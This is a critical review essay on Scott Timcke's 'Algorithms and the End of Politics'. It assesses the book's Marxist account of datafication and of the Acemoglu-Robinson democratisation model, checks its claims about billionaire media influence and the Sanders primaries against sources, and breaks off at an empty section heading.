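# Scott Timcke's "Algorithms and the End of Politics" (2021)

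## What is the book, and what does it mean by the end of politics?

*Algorithms and the End of Politics: How Technology Shapes 21st-Century American Life* is a Marxist study of computing and politics in the United States by the sociologist Scott Timcke. Timcke argues that the owners of capital have taken control of the country's computing and use it for their own ends, and that turning human life into data makes it harder for people to dispute or change how their society works. Bristol University Press published the 198-page book on 15 February 2021. A free edition followed when Knowledge Unlatched, an organisation that pays publishers to make their books free to read, included it in a 2023 collection of backlist titles.

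Timcke took his doctorate at Simon Fraser University in Canada and then held a tenure-track lectureship in communication studies at the University of the West Indies in St Augustine, Trinidad and Tobago, according to Research ICT Africa's *Scott Timcke*. He calls himself an outsider to American politics. He signed the acknowledgements in June 2020 at Kempton Park, near Johannesburg, five months before the US presidential election. Donald Trump therefore appears throughout as the sitting president, though his first term had ended nearly four weeks before the book came out.

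Much of the argument predates the book. Timcke (2017), in *Capital, State, Empire*, examined what he saw as a long American habit of turning communication technologies into weapons. The later book also examines the security state, but extends the analysis to social inequality at large. Two chapters began as articles in the journal *tripleC*. Chapter 3 grew out of *The Civil War in the American Ruling Class* (Timcke, 2018), and Chapter 2 is a version of *The One-Dimensionality of Econometric Data* (Timcke, 2020). He signed the 2018 article from the University of the West Indies and the 2020 article as an independent scholar, so he had probably left the post before he finished the book.

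The first two chapters cover computation and economic statistics as ways of taking questions out of dispute, and the next two cover the ruling class and the digital media it controls. The last three cover data and whiteness, misinformation, and the use of artificial intelligence for security and war.

### The Marxist vocabulary

A mode of production, in Marx's sense, is a society's means of producing things together with the relations under which people use them, including who owns the machines, who works them and who keeps the product. Timcke follows Marx's 1859 preface in treating this arrangement as the base on which law, government and habits of thought rest. He gives it priority in explanation but does not think it explains everything. He notes that a white man and a black woman may belong to the same class yet live under capitalism in very different ways.

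In the Marxist tradition, class is a relation between a group that produces a surplus and another that has the authority to take it. In everyday speech, it is a rank that income or schooling can measure. A well-paid engineer and the owner of a small factory may earn the same sum and still belong to different classes in the Marxist sense. Timcke had made this point in 2018 against the writer Michael Lind, who counted corporate and professional managers as the dominant class. Timcke replied that managers do not become capitalists by doing what capitalists want. Oddly, he then supported the distinction with a measure of rank, noting that a household needed about $4 million to enter the richest 1 per cent and $111 million to enter the richest 0.01 per cent. Those figures show the gaps among the rich, but not who employs whom.

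The surplus here is surplus value, the value workers produce beyond what they are paid. Suppose a warehouse worker has an eight-hour shift and in five hours adds value equal to her day's wage. The owner keeps the value she adds in the other three, so Marx's rate of surplus value is three-fifths, or 60 per cent. Now suppose the owner installs software that speeds up the work, so that she covers the same wage in four hours. The unpaid part of the shift grows to four hours and the rate rises to 100 per cent, although her pay and hours haven't changed. Marxists therefore ask who owns any new technology and how it changes the division between paid and unpaid work. Owners also depend on workers for profit. Timcke says Marxists focus on workers because this dependence gives workers leverage, whether or not they are the most oppressed group or the largest.

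Capitalists do not have to sit in government for this to happen. Timcke borrows from the sociologist Fred Block, who wrote in 1977 that "the ruling class does not rule". Elected officials need private profits and healthy markets to fund the state's programmes, and rich patrons to fund their campaigns, so they tend to serve capital whatever they personally believe. Timcke therefore thinks commentary on Trump's character is mostly wasted effort.

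Timcke goes beyond Block's formula, however, and argues that the American ruling class has become conscious of itself and now uses politics deliberately for its own benefit. In the conclusion he reconciles the two claims by arguing that capitalism can reproduce itself without a class-conscious ruling class, but that extreme inequality has produced one anyway. The claims are consistent, but they need different kinds of evidence, since a government's dependence on investment doesn't prove that the investors have a plan.

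### From captured computing to foreclosed politics

Timcke lays out his thesis in the acknowledgements and the first few pages of the introduction. He starts from the view that capitalism harms democracy by producing inequality, which sharpens social divisions and makes democratic life harder. He claims that the ruling class has captured computational resources and uses them to advance its agenda. This capture includes ownership of the companies and equipment, the purposes for which engineers build systems, and the kind of reasoning those systems carry out.

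The next step is datafication, his term for both the conversion of human practices into things a computer can process and the political campaign to let computation oversee human life. Datafication is part of what he calls the "great simplification", in which technology grows more complicated while the social world becomes simpler, because very different activities become quantities that a firm can compare, compute and sell. His example is finance, where the same technical apparatus that uses banking codes to move money between regions instantly can also use credit card data to deny a person's movement.

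Simplification changes what a society argues about. Here Timcke distinguishes the social question from social problems. The social question, a phrase with a long history in European politics, asks how a society should organise its economy and institutions, including whether they should be capitalist at all. Social problems are separate difficulties that officials expect to largely settle by measuring and managing them. Take unemployment (the example is not his). An agency that treats it as a social problem counts claimants, scores their prospects and matches them to vacancies. People who raise the social question ask why anyone's livelihood should depend on whether an employer can profit from hiring them. Better matching may help many claimants, but it doesn't address that question. Datafication favours the social-problem approach because a database can hold vacancies and scores but has no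 obvious place for a dispute over ownership.

Finally, Timcke argues that giving computers real power to decide "risks foreclosing politics". Inequalities that people once had to defend in public would be built into software, which he calls encoded subordination, and capitalist relations would become fixed. He warns that if this happens, the retreat of democracy that Trump personifies will become permanent.

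Some of these steps are better supported than others. The definition of datafication is clear enough, and the contrast between question and problems is useful even to a reader who rejects the rest. The capture of computing is an empirical claim, which Timcke makes in the introduction without proving it. He says he takes the judgement that datafication has weakened democracy from other Marxist writers on digital life, including Jodi Dean and Nick Srnicek, and means to build on it. He also ranks good concepts above the accuracy of particular descriptions, because researchers need concepts to produce the descriptions. That priority is defensible, but it leaves a lot to be shown in the later chapters.

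### What comes to an end

Timcke never defines the phrase "the end of politics". On a strong reading, it means that politics is over, with algorithms and their owners now making the decisions and citizens left with nothing to contest. Some passages suggest this reading. For example, he writes that mainstream party politics in the United States contains "basically no political conflicts", because Republicans serve capital outright and Democrats preserve what they can in a form that prepares the next round of exploitation.

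The rest of the book contradicts the strong reading. Timcke describes factions of the rich fighting one another, expects much struggle ahead and is encouraged by the revival of American socialism. In the conclusion he denies that any sociological law makes algorithmic life discriminatory, and he calls for mass participation to keep politics "an open human activity", which implies that it is still open. In the sentence about foreclosure he is warning of a risk, and he immediately adds that debate about the social question may well continue, but people may lose the ability to act on it in ways that conflict with capitalist principles.

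So the better reading is the weaker one, that some options drop out of politics while plenty of politics goes on. Timcke moves between two forms of this claim. In one, people stop raising certain options because they have come to believe there is no alternative to capitalism. In the other, people raise those options freely but find that the institutions able to carry them out are in private hands or fixed in code. A survey or a reading of the press might test the first form, while the second calls for evidence about who controls which decisions.

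The phrase "end of politics" is hard to interpret partly because Timcke uses "politics" in two senses. When he attacks liberals for their complacency, he says that politics as it really is consists in allocating suffering and deciding who lives and who dies. This kind of politics cannot end, because a credit-scoring system allocates hardship just as a parliament does. The second kind, in which the people affected argue about the allocation and have some power to change it, can end. In the conclusion, he writes of "ostensibly depoliticized issues", meaning issues that look technical but are as political as ever. This puts the book close to work on "post-politics", the study of how expert management and enforced consensus crowd out conflict over fundamentals, and del Nido (2021), in *Book Review*, recommends it to readers with that interest.

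The introduction also has a section on the end of neoliberal politics. Timcke thinks neoliberalism, the decades-long project of subjecting everything to market reasoning, is giving way to something new, and that datafication creates new sites of struggle. On this account, one kind of politics ends and another begins, which is very different from what most people would expect from the title.

### The quarrel with progressive neoliberalism

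Timcke blames the rich for the fact that questions about capitalism have dropped out of public argument, but he spends more of his introduction on liberals who opposed Trump. They want inclusion and decent conduct but leave the market alone, an outlook he calls progressive neoliberalism. He traces it to the twentieth century, when firms outgrew local government and liberals concentrated power in the national state and handed the regulation of business to professional experts. Those experts learned to adjust distribution within capitalism and stopped asking about capitalism itself. That, he says, helps explain why people now speak of social problems and no longer of the social question. On this account, public argument began to narrow well before anyone had a smartphone, and algorithms can at most have narrowed it further.

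Timcke makes his case through three writers. The historian Timothy Snyder published *On Tyranny* in 2017 as a guide to resisting authoritarian rule. Timcke grants that Snyder is useful on how people obey in advance, and acknowledges his worry about paramilitaries and his recommendation of peaceful marches. But he complains that Snyder appeals to decency where he should demand material provision, and that he offers trivial advice such as clearing one's browser history or getting a passport. Timcke also criticizes Snyder's silence about concentrated wealth, with some justification. But *On Tyranny* is a pamphlet of lessons for individuals, and Timcke faults it for not being a theory of capitalism. Privacy is also not a trivial matter for a book about surveillance like Timcke's, although he later argues, using the fitness app Strava, that people cannot protect their privacy individually.

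Timcke discusses John Ikenberry, a scholar of international relations, at greater length. Ikenberry defends the order of alliances and rules that the United States led after 1945. He thinks its worldwide spread caused crises of authority and social purpose, and he wants a return to the principles of the New Deal, which he credits with inclusive growth and with taming capitalism somewhat. Timcke asks how much confidence anyone can place in principles that did not withstand neoliberalism, and how much credit an order deserves when its builders shed blood abroad. These are good questions, but the label fits Ikenberry badly, since by Timcke's own summary he does have a view of what markets do when governments leave them alone. They disagree about whether reform can last. Timcke thinks it cannot while capitalists keep the power to reverse it, and in the conclusion he says that only an entrenched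 workers' democracy would last. Ikenberry could answer that the defeat of New Deal principles is weak evidence against them, because the left has also lost ground over the same half-century.

The third is the novelist Salman Rushdie, who wrote in the *New Yorker* in 2018 about polarisation and the loss of a shared reality. Rushdie's remedy was to get better at winning the argument over what is true. Timcke identifies this with the liberalism of the philosopher John Rawls, in which citizens who disagree exchange reasons under fair rules, and replies that money has already distorted the exchange. For at least thirty years, he writes, industrial firms have stirred up a debate about climate change in order to delay regulation. This is a strong example, because arguing well is a poor defence against an opponent who profits from prolonging the argument. But Timcke overreaches when he says that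 this kind of approach arguably allowed fascism to emerge. Rawls published his main work in 1971, so the claim cannot literally be about the 1930s, and Timcke does not trace how procedural liberalism led to Trump. He also treats Rushdie's essay as if it were meant to be a full answer, even though he quotes Rushdie admitting that he doesn't have one.

Timcke draws his conclusions about liberal thought from a thin sample of a pamphlet, an article on world order and a magazine essay. He concludes that when progressive neoliberals invoke democracy they mean their own class's way of life, and that hardly anyone outside Marxism sees that capitalism's contradictions can be managed but never solved without political realignment. The first claim is about motives, which these texts cannot establish. The second is in tension with his use of Michael Sandel, a non-Marxist critic of liberalism whom he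 quotes on how liberals "made [their] peace with concentrated power". The narrower charge that a defence of democracy is seriously incomplete if it leaves out who owns what does hold against Snyder and Rushdie.

### Technology without determinism

Timcke rejects technological determinism, the view that inventions drive social change by their own force, though the book's subtitle about how technology shapes American life might suggest it. He draws on Rick Gruneau's 1996 social theory of media. Gruneau grants that a technology's properties may suit it to some uses more than others, but argues that it has no political meaning of its own because people make and use it amid historical, social and economic contests. On this view, the internet is neither democratic nor authoritarian by nature. Gruneau also rejects treating a technology as a mere reflection of the society around it, since technologies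 help shape social conditions. Timcke extends these arguments to code, algorithms and databases, and adds that differences between companies and between regulators affect what appears on a platform.

This lets him blame the present use of computing without rejecting computers themselves. He thinks the same techniques could help people flourish under other owners and other rules. But he risks replacing one determinism with another. He warns against too rigid an idea of historical development, yet he also calls class struggle the "first and last force" behind developments in communication, which leaves rather little role for Gruneau's other forces.

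## How does the book say data and calculation take questions out of politics?

Timcke gives two accounts of how a political question becomes a technical one. Chapter 1 is about technology companies and critics who, in his view, settle for better privacy settings, fairer data and more diverse staff at those companies. Chapter 2 is about economists, whose equations he thinks leave little room for argument about what a society should want.

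### Strava and the limits of consent

In late 2017 the fitness company Strava published a Global Heat Map of where people had exercised with its app, based on 700 million activities from two years of use. Researchers soon noticed that any visitor to the map could also see secret military bases, patrols and supply routes. Thatcher (2018), in *Your Data Is You, But It's Not Your Own*, credits Nathan Ruser with the discovery, while Timcke cites John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, a digital security research group.

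Timcke argues that if even special forces could not choose the right privacy settings, the fault lies in how platforms design privacy rather than with the soldiers. Privacy International's *Strava fitness app exposes jogging routes around military bases* confirms that Strava offered an opt-out, but describes the design as confusing and adds that anonymising the data did not remove the danger. Although one anonymous jog reveals little, fifty around the same rectangle in a desert reveal a perimeter fence, which endangers even soldiers who never used the app.

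The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci concluded more broadly, in *How data breach can profile and track you down*, that people can't manage data privacy individually. In an interview for The World's *Recent discovery on Strava heat map points out the ease of leaking* (2018), she said that companies can't adequately inform their users, so users' consent isn't informed. She wants strict controls on how companies collect, store and sell data, and penalties for breaches. She still hopes that regulation can make "meaningful informed consent" possible.

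Timcke agrees with most of this but thinks Tufekci stops too early. In his view, the trouble will continue as long as the law treats data as private property, and consent is "a downstream matter". Strava's terms partly fit that description. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *If You Can't Take the Heat Map*, the company's privacy policy claimed the right to use aggregated location data for its own purposes, including selling or licensing it. But a privacy policy doesn't establish ownership, and Timcke cites no statute or judgment that makes the data Strava's property. Ownership also explains the episode less well than he suggests, since a public health service that ran the same app and published the same map would have exposed the same bases. Ownership better explains why a company collects so much data and what it later does with it.

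Timcke's example of later uses is a patent application Facebook filed for software to sort its users by class. In his own hypothetical scenario, banks aim advertisements for high-interest loans at working-class users, perhaps because of their parents' credit history. A patent application shows what a company has thought of, which may be very different from what it sells, and Timcke concedes that such software predicts badly. He overlooks that software like this sorts people by rank and not by class in the Marxist sense, which would have helped his argument.

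### Opacity, bias and purpose

When software rejects a loan application, the applicant usually can't find out why. In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity that can cause this. Companies keep their code secret to protect their market position, most people can't read code, and some machine-learning systems are so mathematically complex that even specialists struggle to understand them. She recommends having auditors inspect code and offering technical education to groups historically left out of computing.

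Timcke accepts that these measures would do some good, but he traces each kind of opacity back to capitalism. Secrecy puts a company's property rights above the public's rights to equality and freedom from discrimination. Ignorance of code follows from a division of labour in which some classes get far more training than others. He compares the risk from complexity to that of derivatives trading before 2008, which people understood only in hindsight, and suspects that capitalists take such risks whatever tools the analysts use. Audits do not curb the pursuit of profit, and he draws a parallel with the press. It has ombudsmen and watchdogs, yet major American outlets gave only 0.2 per cent of their coverage to poverty, in a country with nearly 50 million poor people.

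This is a good argument against relying on auditors employed by the companies, but it is weaker against auditors with a legal right to inspect, because that right would itself limit the property rights Timcke complains of. He also overstates when he writes that corporations are "legally compelled to extract profits". American company law gives directors wide discretion, and the Supreme Court observed in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014) that the law does not require them to put profit before everything else. This overstatement doesn't undermine his argument, because competition and shareholders push managers to put profit first anyway.

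Timcke is more convincing on facial recognition. The technology has worked poorly on black faces, and liberal critics propose better data and more diverse engineers. Timcke replies that this would improve a tool for policing and imprisonment, when people ought to be asking whether anyone should use it that way. If the software recognised everyone equally well, the complaint about errors would be resolved, but the objection to police tracking crowds would be stronger. Timcke borrows the writer Joanne McNeil's observation that companies can talk comfortably about "bias" because the word implies a definite solution, which is to become unbiased. In this case, a dispute about purposes does narrow to one about measurement. But errors still matter to people the police arrest by mistake, and reformers can object to both the errors and the use.

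Timcke also compares automated classification with apartheid. In the late 1940s, South Africa's new National Party government consolidated racial classification in law. Each person's assigned group then largely determined their civic standing and how much oppression they faced. Officials could think of their decisions as objective because they were applying categories recorded in a register. Timcke suggests that the threat from the American combination of state and platforms is harder to understand, because the companies' algorithms are secret while apartheid's logic was explicit.

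The comparison shows how a register can make inequality routine, but it also suggests that secrecy is not the main danger. Black South Africans knew how and why the state classified them, but this gave them little protection because the state denied them equal political rights and imposed the categories by force. Opening up the code may likewise do little for people who cannot act on what they learn. That is a stronger objection to Burrell's remedies than the one Timcke makes. But the comparison has a limit, because Americans who dislike a platform's categories can vote, sue or campaign against them.

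Timcke uses the philosopher Andrew Feenberg's term "technical code" to explain how inequality gets into software even when programmers aren't prejudiced. The term refers to the combination of a social demand with a technical specification. For example, a lender wants to avoid losses, and an engineer turns that demand into a rule favouring applicants with long repayment records (the example is not Feenberg's). The rule treats identical records the same way, but people whom banks refused in the past have short records, so the lender refuses them again. Feenberg argues that such a rule discriminates in context, even though it looks fair in isolation. Owners choose these rules privately, although the public is subject to them.

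Feenberg reasons that if designs contain social choices, people could make different ones, so he rejects the view that technology must end in dystopia. Timcke follows him in treating computing as a place for political struggle. Timcke also widens the word "algorithm" to include bureaucratic procedure and even economic value, which he describes as a procedure for sorting, ordering and predicting. This lets him include performance targets, which lead employees to satisfy the measures and neglect goals that nobody measures. But offices had that problem long before they had computers, and if every procedure is an algorithm, it is hard to say what datafication has changed.

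### Who produces a platform's profits?

Timcke argues that platforms exploit their employees but get their wealth mainly from unpaid labour and from "looting" other industries. Facebook's users write posts and read one another's, generating data as they do so, and the company sells advertisers the chance to reach them. "Looting" is his term for what Silicon Valley calls disruption, above all the damage to the news and advertising businesses.

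Scholars of digital media have long argued over the claim about unpaid labour, a debate Timcke doesn't go into here. In 2010 the media theorist Christian Fuchs argued that companies exploit their users "infinitely". He reasoned that because users receive no pay, the paid part of their time is zero and Marx's rate of surplus value has no limit. By this measure, someone who scrolls through photographs for ten minutes is more exploited than a warehouse worker on a full shift, which is a reason to doubt that the formula applies.

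Arvidsson and Colleoni objected in *Value in informational capitalism and on the internet* (2012) that value creation online has little to do with time, and that social media companies generally realise their value in financial markets. Jakob Rigi argued that digital information has no value in Marx's sense and earns its owners rent. Advertising revenue may also be a kind of rent. Suppose a shoe company pays Facebook $10 to reach a customer. If users are workers, they helped to make what the $10 buys. If the payment is rent, the $10 comes from the surplus that workers in the shoe factory produced for their employer. Facebook gets a share of that surplus because it controls access to the customer, much as a landlord on a busy street gets a share of a shop's takings.

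Defenders of the labour theory have replied to its critics. Fuchs argued that Arvidsson and Colleoni had misunderstood Marx. *Digital Information and Value*, a response to Rigi, argues that intellectual property is what allows information to carry the value of labour time as a commodity. *Value and Productive Labour in the Era of Digital Technologies* (2024) addresses advertising more directly, treating targeted advertising space as a product created by users' labour. This is somewhat plausible, since a targeted slot is worth more to an advertiser than an untargeted one and the difference depends on what users have done. But their activity might instead be raw material that paid engineers turn into a product.

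The dispute has political consequences. If users are workers, they have some of the leverage that Timcke attributes to workers, and could in principle strike by logging off. If platforms' income is rent, the more obvious remedies are to tax them, break them up or take them into public ownership. Timcke's charge of looting fits the rent theory better, because advertising money that used to go to newspapers is not new value that users created by posting. He could drop the claim about unpaid labour and still show that Facebook profits from people who have no say in how it operates.

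### Revolution as an equation

Chapter 2 concerns the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson, who set out in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* to explain why ruling elites sometimes give everyone else the vote. Timcke calls their work econometrics, the use of statistics to estimate economic relationships, and treats it as typical of mainstream political economy.

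Acemoglu and Robinson start with a society of rich elites and poor citizens. They write θ for the elite's share of total income and µ for the share that a revolution would destroy. If the poor do nothing, they have 1 − θ of the income. If they revolt, they always win, the elite gets nothing, and the poor divide the remaining 1 − µ. The poor therefore gain from revolting when 1 − µ > 1 − θ, or equivalently, when θ > µ.

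Suppose total income is 100 and the elite takes 60, leaving the poor with 40. The poor would gain from a revolution that destroys 50, because they would end up with the remaining 50, but they would lose from one that destroys 70 and leaves them with 30. The poor will accept more destruction in a more unequal society.

The threat of revolt also comes and goes, because people can organise only at certain moments. In a crisis the elite can promise to share its income, but nothing makes it keep the promise once the crisis has passed. If revolt would leave the poor with 50 a year, as before, the elite might raise their income from 40 to 55 only in years when they threaten to revolt. If they can make that threat in one year out of ten, they can expect an average of 41.5 (ignoring the discount people apply to future income), so they do better to revolt. If they can make it in nine years out of ten,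 they can expect 53.5 and will accept the deal. A well-organised working class may therefore make democracy less likely, because the elite has to keep paying. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why nineteenth-century Germany, with its strong labour movement, got a welfare state before it got full democracy.

When promises are not enough, the elite has to choose between repression and democracy. Democracy moves power to the citizens, so they can enforce redistribution themselves. The elite accepts it only if repression would leave it worse off, and if the citizens would gain at least as much from democracy as from revolt. In this model, democracy emerges only at intermediate levels of inequality, because very equal societies face no threat of revolution, and in very unequal ones the rich would lose so much in a democracy that they prefer repression.

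Timcke reproduces this result with mistakes. In the condition for repression, he compares two threshold values with each other, where the original compares the actual cost of repression with a threshold. One of his conditions can never hold, because it requires the threshold that is always higher to be the lower one. He also writes that the poor prefer "weak democracy" to revolution, when the original condition is that they like democracy at least as much as revolution. More seriously, his summary in plain English treats redistributing income as a form of democratization. Acemoglu and Robinson's argument depends on the difference, since an elite that redistributes income keeps the power to take it back.

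### The charge of reification

Timcke's main objection, which does not depend on these details, is that economists turn struggles between people into objects such as growth or inequality, forget that they have done so, and offer officials the results as neutral facts. In the 2020 article behind the chapter, he called econometrics "a reified practice". The idea comes from Lukács, who described employers doing the same to work by measuring it with the clock. Work varies in effort, skill and tedium, but an employer's ledger records it as equal hours, and a relation between the employer and the worker starts to look like a quantity of time.

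Timcke takes from Marcuse the idea of a one-dimensional society, which absorbs dissent and makes any other order hard to imagine. Marcuse wrote about the United States after the Second World War, where wealth had grown but work had become longer and more intense. Timcke believes econometrics helps run that kind of society and gives people no occasion to question it.

Timcke finds some good evidence in the history of economic statistics. He cites the historian Adam Tooze, who describes how nearly 40 states produced estimates of national income just after the war and 80 did a decade later. Attention shifted from the division of income between labour and capital to productivity and the business cycle. Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of a country's output, can rise even if owners take the whole gain. The economist Thomas Piketty adds that GDP leaves out the wear on capital and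 the profits that flow between countries. A government that judges itself by GDP can avoid much argument about who benefits.

This criticism fits Acemoglu and Robinson poorly, however. The equations Timcke discusses are game theory, the mathematical study of how people choose when the outcome depends on what others choose. Acemoglu and Robinson deduce their result from assumptions about what each group wants, so his complaints about bad data and misleading indicators do not affect it. The charge of reification is still partly justified. Acemoglu and Robinson say they use µ loosely, to cover both the damage a revolution does to production and the difficulty of getting people to join one. The same number therefore represents both ruined machinery and solidarity among the poor, which is close to what Lukács meant by reification.

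Acemoglu and Robinson are open about class conflict in their mathematical work. They assume that politics is "inherently conflictual" and compare their social groups to Marxist classes. In *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9*, Acemoglu (2024) still teaches that when the rich rule, the poor have influence only through the threat of revolution. This brings back the division of income that, on Tooze's account, the national statistics pushed aside. But the conflict is only about income. Citizens who win a revolution share out what is left, and the model leaves out whether they should organise work differently or do without owners. Timcke notes that Acemoglu and Robinson recognise class struggle over distribution, and he is right that this falls short of the social question. But the fault lies in their choice of subject rather than in the algebra, since Marx also used a ratio to describe exploitation.

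Timcke uses numbers too, to dispute Acemoglu and Robinson's description of American economic institutions as inclusive. He points out that the richest 1 per cent own about 36 per cent of private wealth and more than 60 per cent of business equity, and that Bill Gates, Jeff Bezos and Warren Buffett together own more than the poorer half of the population. Near the end of the chapter he concedes that numbers can be useful, citing the United Nations' Millennium Development Goals. He says he opposes extending quantification beyond its "reasonable bounds", but he never explains where those bounds lie. Economists produced both the wealth figures, which lead him directly to an argument about ownership, and the GDP figures, which make that argument easy to avoid.

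## How does the book say the wealthy and the state use digital technology to keep power?

In Chapters 3 and 4 Timcke analyses the wealthy using ideas from Antonio Gramsci, the Italian communist who wrote his best-known work in Mussolini's prisons. Gramsci wanted to explain why people who gain little from a social order so often support it. He used "hegemony" to mean rule by winning consent. A class achieves it when schools, churches, newspapers and everyday habits make its leadership seem natural, and when the class makes enough alliances to keep other groups on its side.

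An organic crisis is a long breakdown in this kind of rule. The rulers can no longer manage the system's contradictions, which also become harder to defend. If the opposing forces are too evenly matched for either to win, a third party may step in. Gramsci called this Caesarism, and Timcke thinks the Trump administration resembles it. He also borrows Gramsci's "war of position", a slow struggle over the institutions that shape opinion. Factions of the rich wage it against one another and against workers, fighting both over the media and through it.

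The theory of Caesarism doesn't fit the United States as neatly as Timcke suggests. It requires a stalemate, but he also says that conditions have never been better for capital and that unions have declined. The stalemate would therefore have to be between factions of the rich, and he doesn't show that they are evenly matched.

### Capitalists or managers?

Michael Lind, a co-founder of the New America think tank, also believes that a class war is under way, but he blames a "managerial elite", which he puts at 10 to 15 per cent of Americans, counting people with advanced degrees. Timcke had already criticised Lind's focus on managers in 2018. Lind says that managers made a pact with organised labour after 1945, partly to ward off communism. When that threat faded, he says, they enriched themselves through mergers, foreign supply chains and tax havens, and workers revolted by turning to populists.

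Timcke accepts most of this history but thinks Lind spreads the blame too widely, because blaming everyone with an advanced degree obscures the responsibility of the owners who employ them. This is a fair criticism, since Lind's measure puts a teacher with a master's degree in the same elite as the head of a bank. But top managers can also be owners. Timcke describes how companies began paying executives in stock options so that they would think like shareholders. Eric Schmidt joined Google as a hired chief executive and became a billionaire this way.

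### Buying influence over the media

The news site Gawker went bankrupt in 2016 after losing a lawsuit that Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, had secretly financed. Thiel called his campaign against the site "specific deterrence". Timcke concludes that any billionaire could destroy almost any news outlet by paying for lawsuits, even meritless ones, because few outlets can afford to defend themselves. American newspapers' revenue fell from $37.8 billion in 2008 to $14.3 billion in 2018.

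Timcke leaves out that the wrestler Hulk Hogan brought the suit because Gawker had published part of a sex tape, and that a Florida jury awarded him $140 million. This makes the suit a poor example of a meritless case. Some states, including California, also let courts dismiss weak suits over speech early and make the plaintiff pay the defendant's legal fees. But Thiel used his fortune to decide which grievance against Gawker would get a full hearing, and the public learned of his role only after the verdict.

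The case of New America is better evidence. Google, Schmidt and Schmidt's family had given the think tank more than $21 million since 1999. Its Open Markets group studied the dominance of companies such as Google, and published a post about Google's antitrust troubles in Europe. New America took the post down, and Barry Lynn, who led the group, and ten colleagues later lost their jobs. (Timcke dates the post to 2016, but it appeared in June 2017.) Anne-Marie Slaughter, New America's president, denied that Google had lobbied for this. But Google's money could influence New America without lobbying, because the think tank already worried about losing it. Slaughter had earlier written to the group that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google, and told them to think about how they were "imperiling" funding for others.

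Timcke's third example is the family of Robert Mercer, a computer programmer who made his fortune at the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies. In 2011 the Mercers put $10 million into Breitbart News, and the money turned it from a collection of blogs into a fully functioning right-wing media organisation. They invested another $5 million in Cambridge Analytica, a company that promised to use personal data to aim political messages at small groups of voters. In the 2016 Republican primary they gave $11 million to a group supporting Ted Cruz, then switched to Trump.

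Timcke admits that "we might never know" whether Cambridge Analytica influenced the 2016 election. He thinks the attempt matters anyway, because it shows a faction of the rich looking for every possible advantage. This is a reasonable claim about intentions, but he also says that such tactics caused electoral upsets and weakened representative democracy, which requires evidence of effects. He calls Thiel a central character in the Cambridge Analytica scandal without connecting him to the company. In several of his own examples, money did not bring success. Cruz lost, and so did Michael Bloomberg, who spent roughly $1 billion on the 2020 Democratic primary. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, bought the *New Republic* to build a digital media company, lost much of his staff and sold it four years later.

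The clearest evidence that donors get what they want has little to do with computing. In 2017 Senator Lindsey Graham said that if Republicans failed to cut taxes, "the financial contributions will stop". Congress then passed a tax cut that Timcke values at $1.5 trillion over ten years. He also describes how one unknown donor gave $17.9 million to the Judicial Crisis Network, which campaigned against Barack Obama's last Supreme Court nominee. By the start of 2020 Trump had appointed 187 federal judges. Timcke thinks these courts will allow what Gramsci called a "passive revolution", meaning change that rulers impose from above. These examples support his case that the rich can entrench their power, but not his claim that they need captured computing to do so.

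### The defeats of Bernie Sanders

Timcke sees Bernie Sanders, the democratic socialist senator who sought the Democratic nomination in 2016 and 2020, as the leader of class struggle "from below". In 2016 he won about 43 per cent of the vote against Hillary Clinton and raised $228 million, nearly 60 per cent of it in donations under $200. Timcke argues that the party's establishment stopped him because he threatened financial interests.

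Timcke's best evidence on the 2016 Democratic primary is an agreement that Donna Brazile, a former interim head of the Democratic National Committee, described in her memoir. In 2015, long before anyone had voted, Clinton's campaign took on the party's debts in return for control over its finances and strategy. Sanders signed an agreement too, but it gave him no such control. Timcke adds that some Sanders supporters did harass people, but that Clinton's allies used the label "Bernie Bros" to blame the whole movement, although young women disproportionately supported him. He finds little compelling evidence of vote tampering.

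In 2020 Sanders took an early lead in delegates. Then Pete Buttigieg and Amy Klobuchar left the race and endorsed Joe Biden, "supposedly" at Obama's urging. A group funded almost entirely by one donor spent $14.8 million to keep Elizabeth Warren competitive, which Timcke says made her a spoiler. He dismisses other explanations as minor compared with the conflict over capitalism.

The main rival explanation is that most Democratic voters preferred someone else, and that in 2020 the party's moderates stopped splitting those voters among themselves. The Federal Election Commission's *2016 Electoral Vote Distribution* shows that Clinton beat Sanders by 53 per cent to 46 in California, 54 to 41 in North Carolina and 66 to 30 in Arkansas, while Sanders won Wisconsin and West Virginia. The Brazile agreement was unfair to Sanders, but Timcke doesn't show that it moved anywhere near 360,000 votes,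 Clinton's margin in California alone.

State of Utah's *2020 Presidential Primary Election State Canvass* (2021) gives Sanders 36.1 per cent of the vote on 3 March and Biden 18.4, but Biden and his fellow moderates Bloomberg, Buttigieg and Klobuchar together had almost 46 per cent. Biden's three rivals had left the race by the time Washington voted a week later. State of Washington's *March 10, 2020 Presidential Primary Results* (2020) gives Sanders a similar 36.6 per cent there and Biden 37.9. The figures suggest that Sanders's lead depended on a crowded field, though the states differ and some of the moderates' supporters may have had Sanders as their second choice. Biden had also gained momentum from voters, as Deseret News reported a "huge surge" for him after his primary win on 29 February.

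Politicians coordinated in both accounts, but the accounts differ on why, and on whether Sanders would otherwise have won. Timcke could reply that donors and hostile media shaped what voters thought possible, but he would need to show how much difference this made. He also asks why black voters so often chose either Biden or Sanders, and allows that they may have voted strategically or weighed several interests. That concession fits the rival account better than his own, because in making it he treats Biden's supporters as people with reasons rather than as an audience managed by the ruling class.

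Timcke wrongly claims that Clinton received "the most votes ever cast in an American election" in 2016, to rebut Democrats who blamed her defeat on sexism. *Official 2016 Presidential General Election Results* (2017) puts her total at 65,853,516. Obama won 69,498,516 votes in 2008, according to 270toWin's *2008 Presidential Election*, and 65,915,795 in 2012, according to 270toWin's *2012 Presidential Election*. Fox Business' *Clinton Ends Up With 2.9 Million More Votes Than Trump* (2016) correctly states that no losing candidate had ever received more votes than Clinton. Even the correct claim wouldn't settle the argument about sexism. Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than one percentage point each, so even a slight prejudice could have cost Clinton the presidency.

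Timcke also mistakenly names Utah, along with Nevada, as an early victory that gave Sanders his lead before the last week of February 2020. Utah voted on 3 March, and PBS NewsHour's *Bernie Sanders wins Utah primary* (2020) reported the result that night. Timcke may have meant New Hampshire, which Sanders won on 11 February. The mistake doesn't affect Timcke's argument, since Sanders did lead early.

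### Race, class and misinformation

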